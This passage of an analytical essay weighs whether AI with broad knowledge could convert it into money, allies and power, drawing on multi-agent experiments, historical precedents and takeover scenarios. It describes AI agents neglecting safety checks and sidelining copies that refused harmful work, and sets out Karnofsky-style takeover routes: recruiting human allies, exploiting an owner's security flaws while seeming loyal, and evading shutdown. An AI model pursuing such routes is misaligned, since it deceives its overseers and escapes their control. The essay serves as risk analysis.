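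Each of those agents pursued only its own task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents the common task of writing a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In a test group of 100 with 28 sepsis patients, the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the 95 percent target. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

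With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with model capability.

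Transcripts of the sepsis runs showed that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Psychologists have called this *diffusion of responsibility* since the 1960s, when they found that a bystander is less likely to help in an emergency if others are present. The models' training data presumably described the effect, but the models still showed it. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down what safety required.

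The teams hadn't failed at everything, because a program that misses more patients also costs less. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that across 12 tasks teams on average did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethical ones. In a simulated consultancy, some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, and the others stopped emailing them and carried on. So copies can coordinate well enough to get results that a client would pay for, while neglecting a goal that none of them is responsible for. These results give no reason to expect poor coordination to keep AI weak.

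Copies of a model also have different goals when they work for different people. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent serving a group of users with a team of copies that each served one user and could message each other. The users had to share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

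| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 95 |

In the contest over computing, larger teams did worse partly because fewer of their members did anything. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the problem was largely timing. A user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read the message before it placed the order. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read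 its messages, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the block.

The agents in these tests had separate memories, and stronger models have come out since, so the tests don't show how well the best possible team of copies would coordinate. The remedies also suggest that much of the problem is how the teams were designed. A team leader, a priority list and a rule about reading messages are ordinary management, and a developer who finds that they work can add them to every team the same day, whereas Phnom Penh needed years to train managers and win over its customers. Coordination among copies that work for one owner therefore looks much less scarce than the sceptic assumes.

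These remedies would be harder to apply in Fukuyama's city. If residents, water workers and the finance minister each had an AI agent, the agents might find a bargain that the people they represent had missed, such as paying the workers in advance. But as in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, each agent would be working for someone with different interests. The researchers could appoint a leader and tell it what to value most, whereas people in a city would first have to agree on who appoints the leader, and the armed resellers would have no reason to send an agent.

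## Can broad knowledge obtain all the other resources at once?

In Phnom Penh, revenue, better water and public trust each helped Ek Sonn Chan get more of the others. The most ambitious reply to step 4 of the sceptical argument is that an AI with expert breadth could do the same on a far larger scale. Each scarce resource has its own experts, who seldom know one another's subjects. A system that knew what all of them know might use a patent to raise money, the money to hire people, the people to build something useful, and the results to win trust. Testing these conversions one at a time would then underestimate their combined effect.

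### Three versions of the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of this argument in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He makes fun of people who contrast intelligence with other sources of power. They say that professional success takes more than intelligence, he writes, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". To those who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money, he replies that humans started with neither guns nor money and invented both.

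Like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, this counts against step 4 only over a very long period. Our species took some 300,000 years, and nearly everyone who contributed built on what earlier people had left.

Nick Bostrom set out the idea more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, written for a reading group on the book, lists the six "superpowers" Bostrom thought an AI would find most useful for taking control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Several correspond to resources the sceptic calls scarce. Bostrom adds that an AI with only some of these abilities could use them to acquire the rest. For instance, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself better social skills.

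Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could plan and invent better than everyone else put together would very probably get its way, so nearly all the disagreement is about whether an AI could reach that point before somebody stopped it.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks an AI wouldn't need superpowers to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he imagines a system that can do any job a person could do remotely. He assumes that training it takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. With the same amount of computing, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies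 could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies, and eventually set up a headquarters on land those allies officially owned.

Karnofsky's argument relies more on the number of AI copies than on what each one knows, although he expects them to have the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders. He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, and asks only whether they could succeed.

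For an AI with expert breadth, the reply needs four premises:

1. **Breadth.** Expertise in many fields is worth much more in one system than it is spread among specialists.
2. **Conversion.** The system can use its knowledge to get each scarce resource, and can control what it gets.
3. **Speed.** It can do this fast enough to matter.
4. **No interference.** Other people don't stop it along the way.

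### Breadth, and what companies already have

Suppose a new battery reaches the market only if five things go right: the chemistry, the patent, the fundraising, the factory and the regulator's approval. An inventor with a 90 percent chance of getting her own part right and a 30 percent chance at each of the others succeeds about 0.7 percent of the time. A system with a 90 percent chance at all five succeeds 59 percent of the time, or 81 times as often.

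But an inventor can hire specialists, and five of them working together would also succeed 59 percent of the time, apart from whatever they lost in finding, paying and understanding one another. Companies exist partly to assemble such teams. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), Grace tests the whole case for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual, and seek resources, yet few people expect them to end civilisation. This may be because they consist of people, who can restrain them. If so, Grace says, the argument about AI has to include that difference explicitly.

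The English East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600 and by the 1820s was the dominant power in India. Its profits paid for soldiers, the soldiers won it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and the taxes paid for more soldiers, most of them Indian. This supports the idea that one resource can be used to gain another, but the company had a royal charter and took more than 150 years to win its first large territory.

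Grace also argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that human power comes less from individual intelligence than from what earlier people discovered, built and organised. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean.

This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's essay, but it supports the case for knowledge, because a language model has learned far more of the recorded knowledge of Bob's society than Bob has. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would easily beat people at drawing on humanity's stock of information. She is less sure they would have Bob's other advantages, such as a job, legal rights and people willing to listen to him.

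*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asks whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that brainpower always brings control. But it is weak evidence about what broad knowledge can do, because elephants can't draw on a written record of what other elephants have discovered.

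### Conversion, and who keeps the proceeds

Most people gain influence by selling their work and spending what they earn. Grace expects a moderately superhuman system to be in Luna's position instead, enriching its owners and customers while keeping little for itself.

Karnofsky suggests two ways around the problem. An AI could give human allies valuable trading strategies or inventions, and in return they would rent servers for it in their own names. Or it could exploit security flaws in its owner's computers, so that it seemed to be making money for the company while it worked on its own plans. Both are possible, but they create new dangers for the AI. An ally who had a profitable strategy and the servers in their own name could keep the money and switch the machines off, and one suspicious engineer could uncover the deception.

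An AI that needed public support might rule through a figurehead, but the figurehead could turn against it. Many rulers have governed under someone else's title. Japan's shoguns did so for most of the period from 1192 to 1868, while the emperors remained the formal sovereigns. But the shoguns had armies, so an emperor who rebelled had few means of winning. An AI that had only good advice to offer would depend on its figurehead much more than a shogun did.

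Conversion also requires room for improvement, which Grace calls headroom. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses as well as anyone. She suggests that forks may already be about 95 percent as good as they can be. Brilliant advertising might soon make people more resistant to advertising, and brilliant prosecutors might face equally brilliant defence lawyers. The persuasion experiments with chatbots suggest some headroom in changing minds, at least when only one side has a chatbot. Even when both sides in a contest are already good, a small lead can be worth a lot, but only while it lasts.

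### How fast the gains could compound

Karnofsky's AIs would reinvest what they earned, so the speed premise depends mostly on a growth rate. Money that grows by a fraction r each month takes ln F / ln(1 + r) months to grow F-fold. Going from $10,000 to $1 billion is a 100,000-fold increase.

| Growth per month | Growth per year | Time from $10,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3-fold | 48 years |
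| 4.3% | 1.7-fold | 23 years |
| 10% | 3.1-fold | 10 years |
| 20% | 8.9-fold | 5 years |
| 50% | 130-fold | 28 months |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting sum. Starting with $100,000 would save about two years at 10 percent a month and less than six months at 50 percent. So an AI's lack of money at the start is a weak reason for confidence if it can sustain a high growth rate, and the sceptic has to explain why it couldn't do so.

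One reason is the size of the market. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which has probably the best long record in finance, made about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, or the 4.3 percent a month in the table. The fund couldn't keep compounding at that rate, because trading on small pricing errors makes them disappear. The firm kept the fund to roughly $10 billion and paid out the profits. A small firm with a popular new product can grow 50 percent a month, but to maintain that rate it has to keep finding new customers, and later new products.

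A second limit is the attention that wealth attracts. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's assets, and one suggested, half-jokingly, that governments would close the stock markets first. Regulators investigate unusual profits, and banks freeze accounts. An AI could spread its money among many accounts to avoid notice. A billion dollars might not attract much notice even in one place, since there are about 3,000 billionaires and the world economy produces a billion dollars of output about every five minutes. But a sum that small relative to the economy is also far from enough to control anything very large.

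The third limit is the slowest conversion in the chain. Suppose an AI multiplies its money by five in each round of business, and each round takes a week of planning, a month of building and five months of winning customers. Growing its money 100,000-fold would take eight rounds, or about 50 months. If the AI could plan and build instantly, it would still take 40 months.

Critics of takeover scenarios think the slow steps would be very slow. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and an advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Like Kording and Marinescu, they also point to diminishing returns to research: the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, with no clear acceleration in science or the economy. Defenders reply that someone who understands a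 problem well makes fewer false starts and needs fewer experiments. They are probably right about many projects, since much of the F-35's delay came from redesigns and faults that better engineers might have avoided. But even a perfect design would have needed factories, pilots and test flights. Hacking and trading involve far fewer steps than building aircraft, so an AI that wanted to move quickly would presumably start with those.

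### Would anyone stop it?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough, because people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together. He also doubts that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check, because AIs with goals unlike ours might side with each other against us. This argument relies on his starting assumption that they would cooperate. In experiments so far, copies of one model working for different users have cooperated imperfectly, though the experimenters gave them no common cause.

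MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will hand control to AI and then find it too hard to take back, so an AI wouldn't have to seize anything. In one example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, a firm that follows its AI blindly will earn more than one that checks every recommendation, and the careful firm will be tempted to drop its checks. A hospital that saved twice as many patients with AI would find it just as hard to go back to working without it.

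The essay is just as pessimistic about an emergency shutdown. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. The essay suggests that a government that couldn't arrange a two-minute blackout would be unlikely to manage to switch off AI for days because some scientists were worried.

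But a tribute is a weak reason to cut the power, and governments have done far more when people were dying. On 11 September 2001, American officials cleared the country's airspace of civilian aircraft within a few hours. In spring 2020, governments around the world closed schools and shops within weeks, at enormous cost and despite fierce disagreement. People could see the harm in both cases. MIRI's point holds up better for a danger that experts still dispute, as they would if an AI behaved well until it was ready to act against people.

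One AI can also be stopped early on by measures less drastic than a national shutdown, such as a bank closing an account or a landlord ending a lease. Interference is easiest in the early rounds of growth, when an AI has few resources and few people depend on it. An AI whose owner approves of its growth would escape most of these checks, because nobody else would see a reason to act.

### Szilard borrows Einstein's name

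The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, more than five years before chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split. According to *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, he applied for a patent on it the next year and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret from Germany. By 1939 he was a refugee in New York without a salaried post, and he had to borrow $2,000 to rent the radium for an experiment at Columbia University. He knew as well as anyone that an atomic bomb might be possible, but he lacked the money and standing to do much about it.

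Szilard made up for this by relying on other people's standing. The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) describes how he planned an approach with two fellow Hungarians, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. Teller drove him to Albert Einstein's holiday house on Long Island, and Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. Einstein hadn't thought of a chain reaction in uranium until Szilard explained it to him that summer, so his signature added the name of the most famous scientist in the world but no expertise that Szilard lacked.

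Even with his reputation, Einstein needed someone else to get his letter to Roosevelt. The economist Alexander Sachs, who had advised Roosevelt, agreed to deliver it in person, but the outbreak of war delayed him, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. The Library of Congress (2020) adds that Sachs feared the president might overlook or misunderstand a letter, so he waited for a meeting and read it aloud to him. They met on 11 October, ten weeks after the date on the letter.

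Roosevelt set up a committee within days. By November it had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, and the first grant was $6,000. In March 1940 Einstein signed another letter, in which he mentioned that Szilard was about to publish a method for producing a chain reaction and raised the question of whether to hold the paper back. Threatening to publish this knowledge was a way to get the government's attention.

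The full bomb programme came later and owed a great deal to Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only one to ten kilograms of uranium-235. British scientists sent their findings to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American committee. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 to ask why nobody had responded, he found that Briggs had left the reports in his safe. The Manhattan Project began in 1942. The National Archives say the letter is credited with launching it, but the three-year gap suggests that the letter mostly led to small experiments and that the British calculation did more to persuade the American government to build a bomb.

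Szilard took only a few weeks to work out how to reach President Roosevelt. Most of the delay came from Roosevelt's busy schedule, the new war and a cautious committee. An AI in Szilard's position could have written the letter on the first day and still had to wait for Sachs's appointment. But it might also have done Frisch and Peierls's short calculation in 1939 and put the result in the letter. That could have saved many months, because the calculation made a bomb look practical. In this case, broad expertise would have considerably sped up the conversion of knowledge into other resources, but the process would still have been slow.

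Szilard also gained little control over what he had started. The army distrusted him, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to have him interned as an enemy alien. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the terms of surrender and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition went through army channels, and Truman probably didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

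### Cortés in Mexico

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. In August 1521 he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 people when he first saw it. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this case to argue that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take over a large region. The Spaniards had better weapons, but the Aztecs could and did kill them. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards had acquired in earlier conquests.

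Cortés took the emperor hostage and governed through him. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. Above all, he allied with cities that resented Aztec rule. For the final siege he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

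This is a military example of the combined reply. Cortés's force grew from 500 men to an army of that size in 25 months, an average of between 22 and 27 percent a month. The growth was uneven, because whole cities joined at once and, in the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the capital and killed a large part of his Spanish force.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett objected that the main cause was disease. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which Native Americans had no immunity, and by some estimates these eventually killed 90 percent or more of the population. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had already captured the emperor and allied with the city-state of Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztecs. The epidemic also killed allies of Cortés, including Maxixcatl, a Tlaxcalan ruler who had helped arrange the alliance. At about the same time,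 Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without the help of an epidemic. Barnett answered that taking trading ports is a much smaller feat than conquering a civilisation.

Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The dates support his revised view of the early successes. However, the final siege of Tenochtitlan came after the epidemic had killed a great many of the city's defenders, including an emperor, and nobody can say whether the city would have fallen otherwise.

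Historians raise a different objection, that Cortés's allies had aims of their own. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples, in which the Spaniards' native allies vastly outnumbered them. Aztec lands surrounded Tlaxcala, and the two had fought for generations, so Tlaxcala's rulers could reasonably think they were using Cortés. Other historians share Restall's view, since a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complained that earlier historians had already demolished most of the myths he attacks.

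If Restall is right, Cortés didn't create most of the power that took Tenochtitlan. It came from people already caught up in a local conflict, and he gave the losing side a reason to act together. That makes him less exceptional, but the precedent is still not reassuring, because companies and governments also have rivals they would like to beat and might welcome an AI that helped them do it. The allies' plans didn't protect them in the end. Tlaxcala kept some privileges, but the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

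Cortés is also a famous success among many failures. Kokotajlo estimates that between half a dozen and a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés, and four of the men survived. He found no rich empire to capture and no large army of discontented subjects to recruit.

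The knowledge that helped Cortés was the kind people rarely write down. Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas a decade later with similar methods, couldn't read. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed. Much of what he learned came through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. When local rulers complained about Aztec taxes, she and a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya translated for him, so he found out which cities might change sides.

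## What each view implies for AI takeoff

Step 5 of the sceptical argument is that power grows only as fast as the scarce inputs, however fast knowledge grows. Szilard, for example, took a few weeks to work out how to reach Roosevelt, but his letter then took ten more to arrive. If this is right, the abilities of AI systems could grow far faster than their effects on the world during a takeoff.

A delay postpones an effect, whereas a speed limit caps how fast it can grow. Suppose an AI's ability grows tenfold every year. If each gain takes two years of trials and paperwork to have an effect, the effect also grows tenfold a year, two years late. But if the effect can grow no faster than capital in the American economy, at 3.4 percent a year, it will be about 1.4 times as large after ten years. Step 5 depends on a speed limit. Moderna's wait for trial volunteers to fall ill was mostly a delay,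 because other companies could test other vaccines at the same time. The shortage of machines for filling vials was a speed limit until somebody built more.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. In economic terms, this is the shadow price of intelligence. It is low when something else is the constraint, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

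The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can do anything a person can do at a computer. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do. He lists five things that would limit it:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and people answer messages at their own pace, and one experiment often depends on the result of another.
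- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks these have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

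Capital is missing from this list because Amodei assumes the computers that trained the AI are available to run it. The second item is a shortage of knowledge, so it counts against the claim that knowledge is abundant (step 3 of the sceptical argument). A system that had read all of physics would still lack measurements that nobody has made.

Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI severely at first, and AI to find ways around them over time. For example, it might develop laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or help to improve clinical trials. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that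 AI could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for others.

Part of his evidence is that people could have made many of these discoveries sooner. He cites the gene-editing method CRISPR, which adapts part of a bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for editing genes in general. If so, CRISPR would be a case of undiscovered public knowledge, like fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. But in 1987 researchers had noticed only an odd repeated stretch of DNA, and nobody showed by experiment that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. For most of those years, a machine that had read every paper would still have lacked this important finding.

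He also thinks regulators should arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. In mid-May 2020, two months after its first trial injection, Moderna had early antibody results but no evidence that vaccinated people were less likely to fall ill. Regulators could have approved a vaccine then only by relying on antibody results, as they did for the boosters two years later, when they knew much more about what antibody levels meant.

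How much human constraints slow an AI depends on how it behaves. Amodei writes that an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get around these constraints. His forecast of five to ten years therefore partly assumes that the AI obeys the law. An AI willing to fake a permit might go faster, at least until the forgery was discovered.

Some readers think Amodei underrates superintelligence. One objects that he seems to assume AIs will stay slightly smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, without explaining why progress would stop there. This reader would rather know how fast AIs could multiply energy production and how soon they could build nanotechnology. Another points out that AIs could put far more thought into each bottleneck than civilisation has ever put into any subject, and asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way around it. A third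 suggests that humanlike robots alone could let AIs run experiments at least ten times faster than they could by working through people.

Amodei partly anticipates the critics in a footnote, where he says AI will probably build better AI, but factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it achieves. The critics are right that nothing in his essay shows that ability will level off. But a much smarter system will achieve much more only if it can take over the slow parts of the work or find another way to do them. The third reader's robots would do that, but better theories of particle physics would not.

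### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model to answer Amodei's question. In the model, research is a collection of tasks, and the effect of AI depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottleneck strength is the substitution parameter ρ from the earlier production function, although Jones uses a different letter. His machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget and uses a machine for a task only if the machine costs no more than a person for the same result.

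In his main example, ρ is −1, machines account for a third of research spending, and they do half of the tasks. Let h be the share of today's human tasks that people still do, and let λ be the factor by which machines become more productive. With these numbers, his formula says that research speeds up by a factor of

9 / [(2 − h)/√λ + 2h]²

If nothing changes, h and λ are both 1 and the answer is 9/3², or 1.

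| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | Machines 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 225 | no limit |

If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still do everything else at the old pace. The limit would rise to 4 times if AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225 times if it took over 90 percent of them. The 2.25 figure may be too high, because much laboratory equipment doesn't get better when AI does. If AI improved only half of the existing machine tasks, the limit would be 1.44 times.

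The limits depend heavily on ρ. If ρ is −0.5 instead of −1, the limits for no further automation, 25 percent and 90 percent become about 3.4, 8 and 3,375. Jones takes −1 from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that ρ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. That work compared different combinations of people, so it may not apply to people working with machines.

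Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists haven't come to understand the economy at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that arithmetic was never the main obstacle in economics, but much weaker evidence about a system that could also choose the question, find the data and write the paper, because Jones's model allows a huge acceleration when AI takes over most of the tasks.

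Jones cites pure mathematics and software design as fields where nearly all of the work is thinking, and drug development and particle physics as fields where much of it is experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that AI could take over 98 percent of the human tasks in mathematics but only 40 percent in drug development. If AI's productivity at those tasks were unlimited, mathematics could go up to 5,625 times as fast, but drug development only up to 6.25 times. So far, software has been less like mathematics than Jones suggests. AI raised GitHub developers' releases far less than their output of code, because people still had to review the code and decide what to ship.

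The model includes costs but not waiting time. A trial that needs six months for enough patients to fall ill takes six months on any budget, so the model's predictions may be too optimistic for a single drug. They may be less wrong for medicine as a whole, because hundreds of drugs can go through their waiting periods at once. Jones also expects the early acceleration to fade in many fields, because discoveries tend to get harder as knowledge advances.

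Averaging happens a second time across the economy, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Progress in one field can't fully make up for slow progress in another, just as a cure for cancer doesn't protect anyone from heart disease. To make overall growth ten times faster, AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of fields. Jones adds that a much smaller speedup would still matter. If productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8, living standards would rise about 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

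### Software and industrial explosions

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of runaway growth. In a *software explosion*, AI systems improve AI software on existing computers. In an *industrial explosion*, AI and robots build factories, which produce more robots and factories.

A software explosion depends on what Forethought's researchers call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 19 months at r = 1.2 and more than 13 years at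 r = 0.7.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought use a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from well below 1 to above 3. They think a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and give about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. The main objection is that AI research also needs experiments, which use computing time. If experiments can't be made to use much less of it, they are like the tasks in Jones's model that AI doesn't take over. Davidson replies that good researchers can learn more from small experiments, which is plausible, but nobody has tested how much more.

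Amodei now expects the software loop soon. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted by Glenn Lockwood, says AI may be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. This is consistent with *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expected AI to improve itself but thought other factors would determine the pace of science outside AI.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Davidson expect industrial growth to start more slowly than a software explosion and then accelerate. At first AI would direct human workers, as Luna directed painters and builders on a small scale. Later, robots would do the physical work, including making more robots. Hadshar and Davidson think a fully automated industry might at first double in roughly a year. Manufacturers might ship about 54,000 humanoid robots in 2026. A fleet of that size would take 16 years to match the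 number of human workers in the world if it doubled every year, or eight years if it quadrupled every year. AI could direct human workers on a large scale much sooner, because the workers already exist and many of them carry a phone that could give them instructions.

### Who gains power, and when

If knowledge isn't the binding constraint and conversion is slow, AI software could improve very fast while the economy changed only as fast as countries could build factories and power lines and pass laws. Most of the gains would go to people who own or control whatever is scarce. In the production function, suppose each input is paid what its last unit adds to output. With one unit of knowledge and one of everything else, each earns half of the income. After a hundredfold increase in knowledge, the owners of the other inputs earn 99 percent of the income if ρ = −1, but only 9 percent if ρ = 0.5.

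The sceptic predicts that chip factories and sites with grid connections will become more valuable as expert advice gets cheaper. Governments would remain in a strong position because they issue permits and can command police and armies. AI developers would gain more from the computers they own than from the knowledge in their models. This assumes that several developers compete, since a company with the only model capable of some valuable job could charge far more for it than the calculation allows.

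If conversion is fast, the effect on the world follows the growth in ability after a short delay. In the earlier example of an AI that reinvested its earnings, turning $10,000 into $1 billion took 40 months, even though planning and building were instant. That is about twice the 19 months needed for ten software doublings, but shorter than an American president's term. On this forecast, the first to control the best system gains the most, because early profits buy computers, robots and allies before rivals can.

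The first year or two would look much the same under both forecasts, with impressive AI systems and an ordinary economy. A drug that AI designs in January won't be in pharmacies by December, whether many or few drugs follow it.

### The jump from unused knowledge

A long wait for scarce inputs, such as robots or legal authority, could make the eventual change more sudden. AI systems can keep gaining knowledge in the meantime, and much of it becomes useful at once when the missing input arrives.

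Jones's formula implies, though he doesn't say so, that the longer AI improves while people still do some research tasks, the more research will speed up when AI takes over those tasks. If machines take over 90 percent of human research tasks at their present productivity, research goes about twice as fast. If they take over the same tasks after their productivity has become unlimited, the speed-up jumps from 2.25 to 225, making research a hundred times faster.

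Something like this has already happened in mathematics, where the models' knowledge went largely unused until they could reason well. Once they could, one of them disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture using algebraic number theory it had already learned.

Robots would probably cause a smaller jump than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that machines are as good at their new tasks as at their old ones, but a robot that can do a technician's job would still work at a limited speed. Suppose machines have become infinitely productive at their existing tasks, and robots then take over 90 percent of the human tasks at a tenth of the human cost. Research would go from 2.25 times its original speed to about 15 times, which is still nearly a sevenfold increase.

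Factories also build robots gradually, which would spread the change over several years. The robots' skills could improve faster, because a maker can send better control software to every connected robot on the same day. A robot that had been greeting visitors in a theme park might then be able to stack shelves, if its hands were good enough.

An AI could gain legal authority even faster. A minister can let it approve building permits by signing one document, and it might already know the building code, the tax rules and the case law. If it could handle a year's applications in a week, builders would become the bottleneck within a month. But a cautious government could start with permits for garden sheds and expand the AI's authority in small steps, which would give people time to find mistakes.

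Much of the stored knowledge might also prove less useful than it looked. A system that has read every surgical textbook would still have to learn how much force a stitch will bear once it had a robot to operate with. In the meantime, people can use some of this knowledge by acting on an AI's advice. The jump should be largest where the knowledge is well recorded, AI is much better than people at the work, and only a single missing permission or machine keeps AI from doing it.

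This makes the sceptical argument less reassuring. If scarce robots and careful laws hold AI back for ten years, those years are useful for preparation. But a decade of slow growth is poor evidence that the eleventh year will be slow, because unused knowledge will have been accumulating throughout.

### Proofs and productivity in 2026

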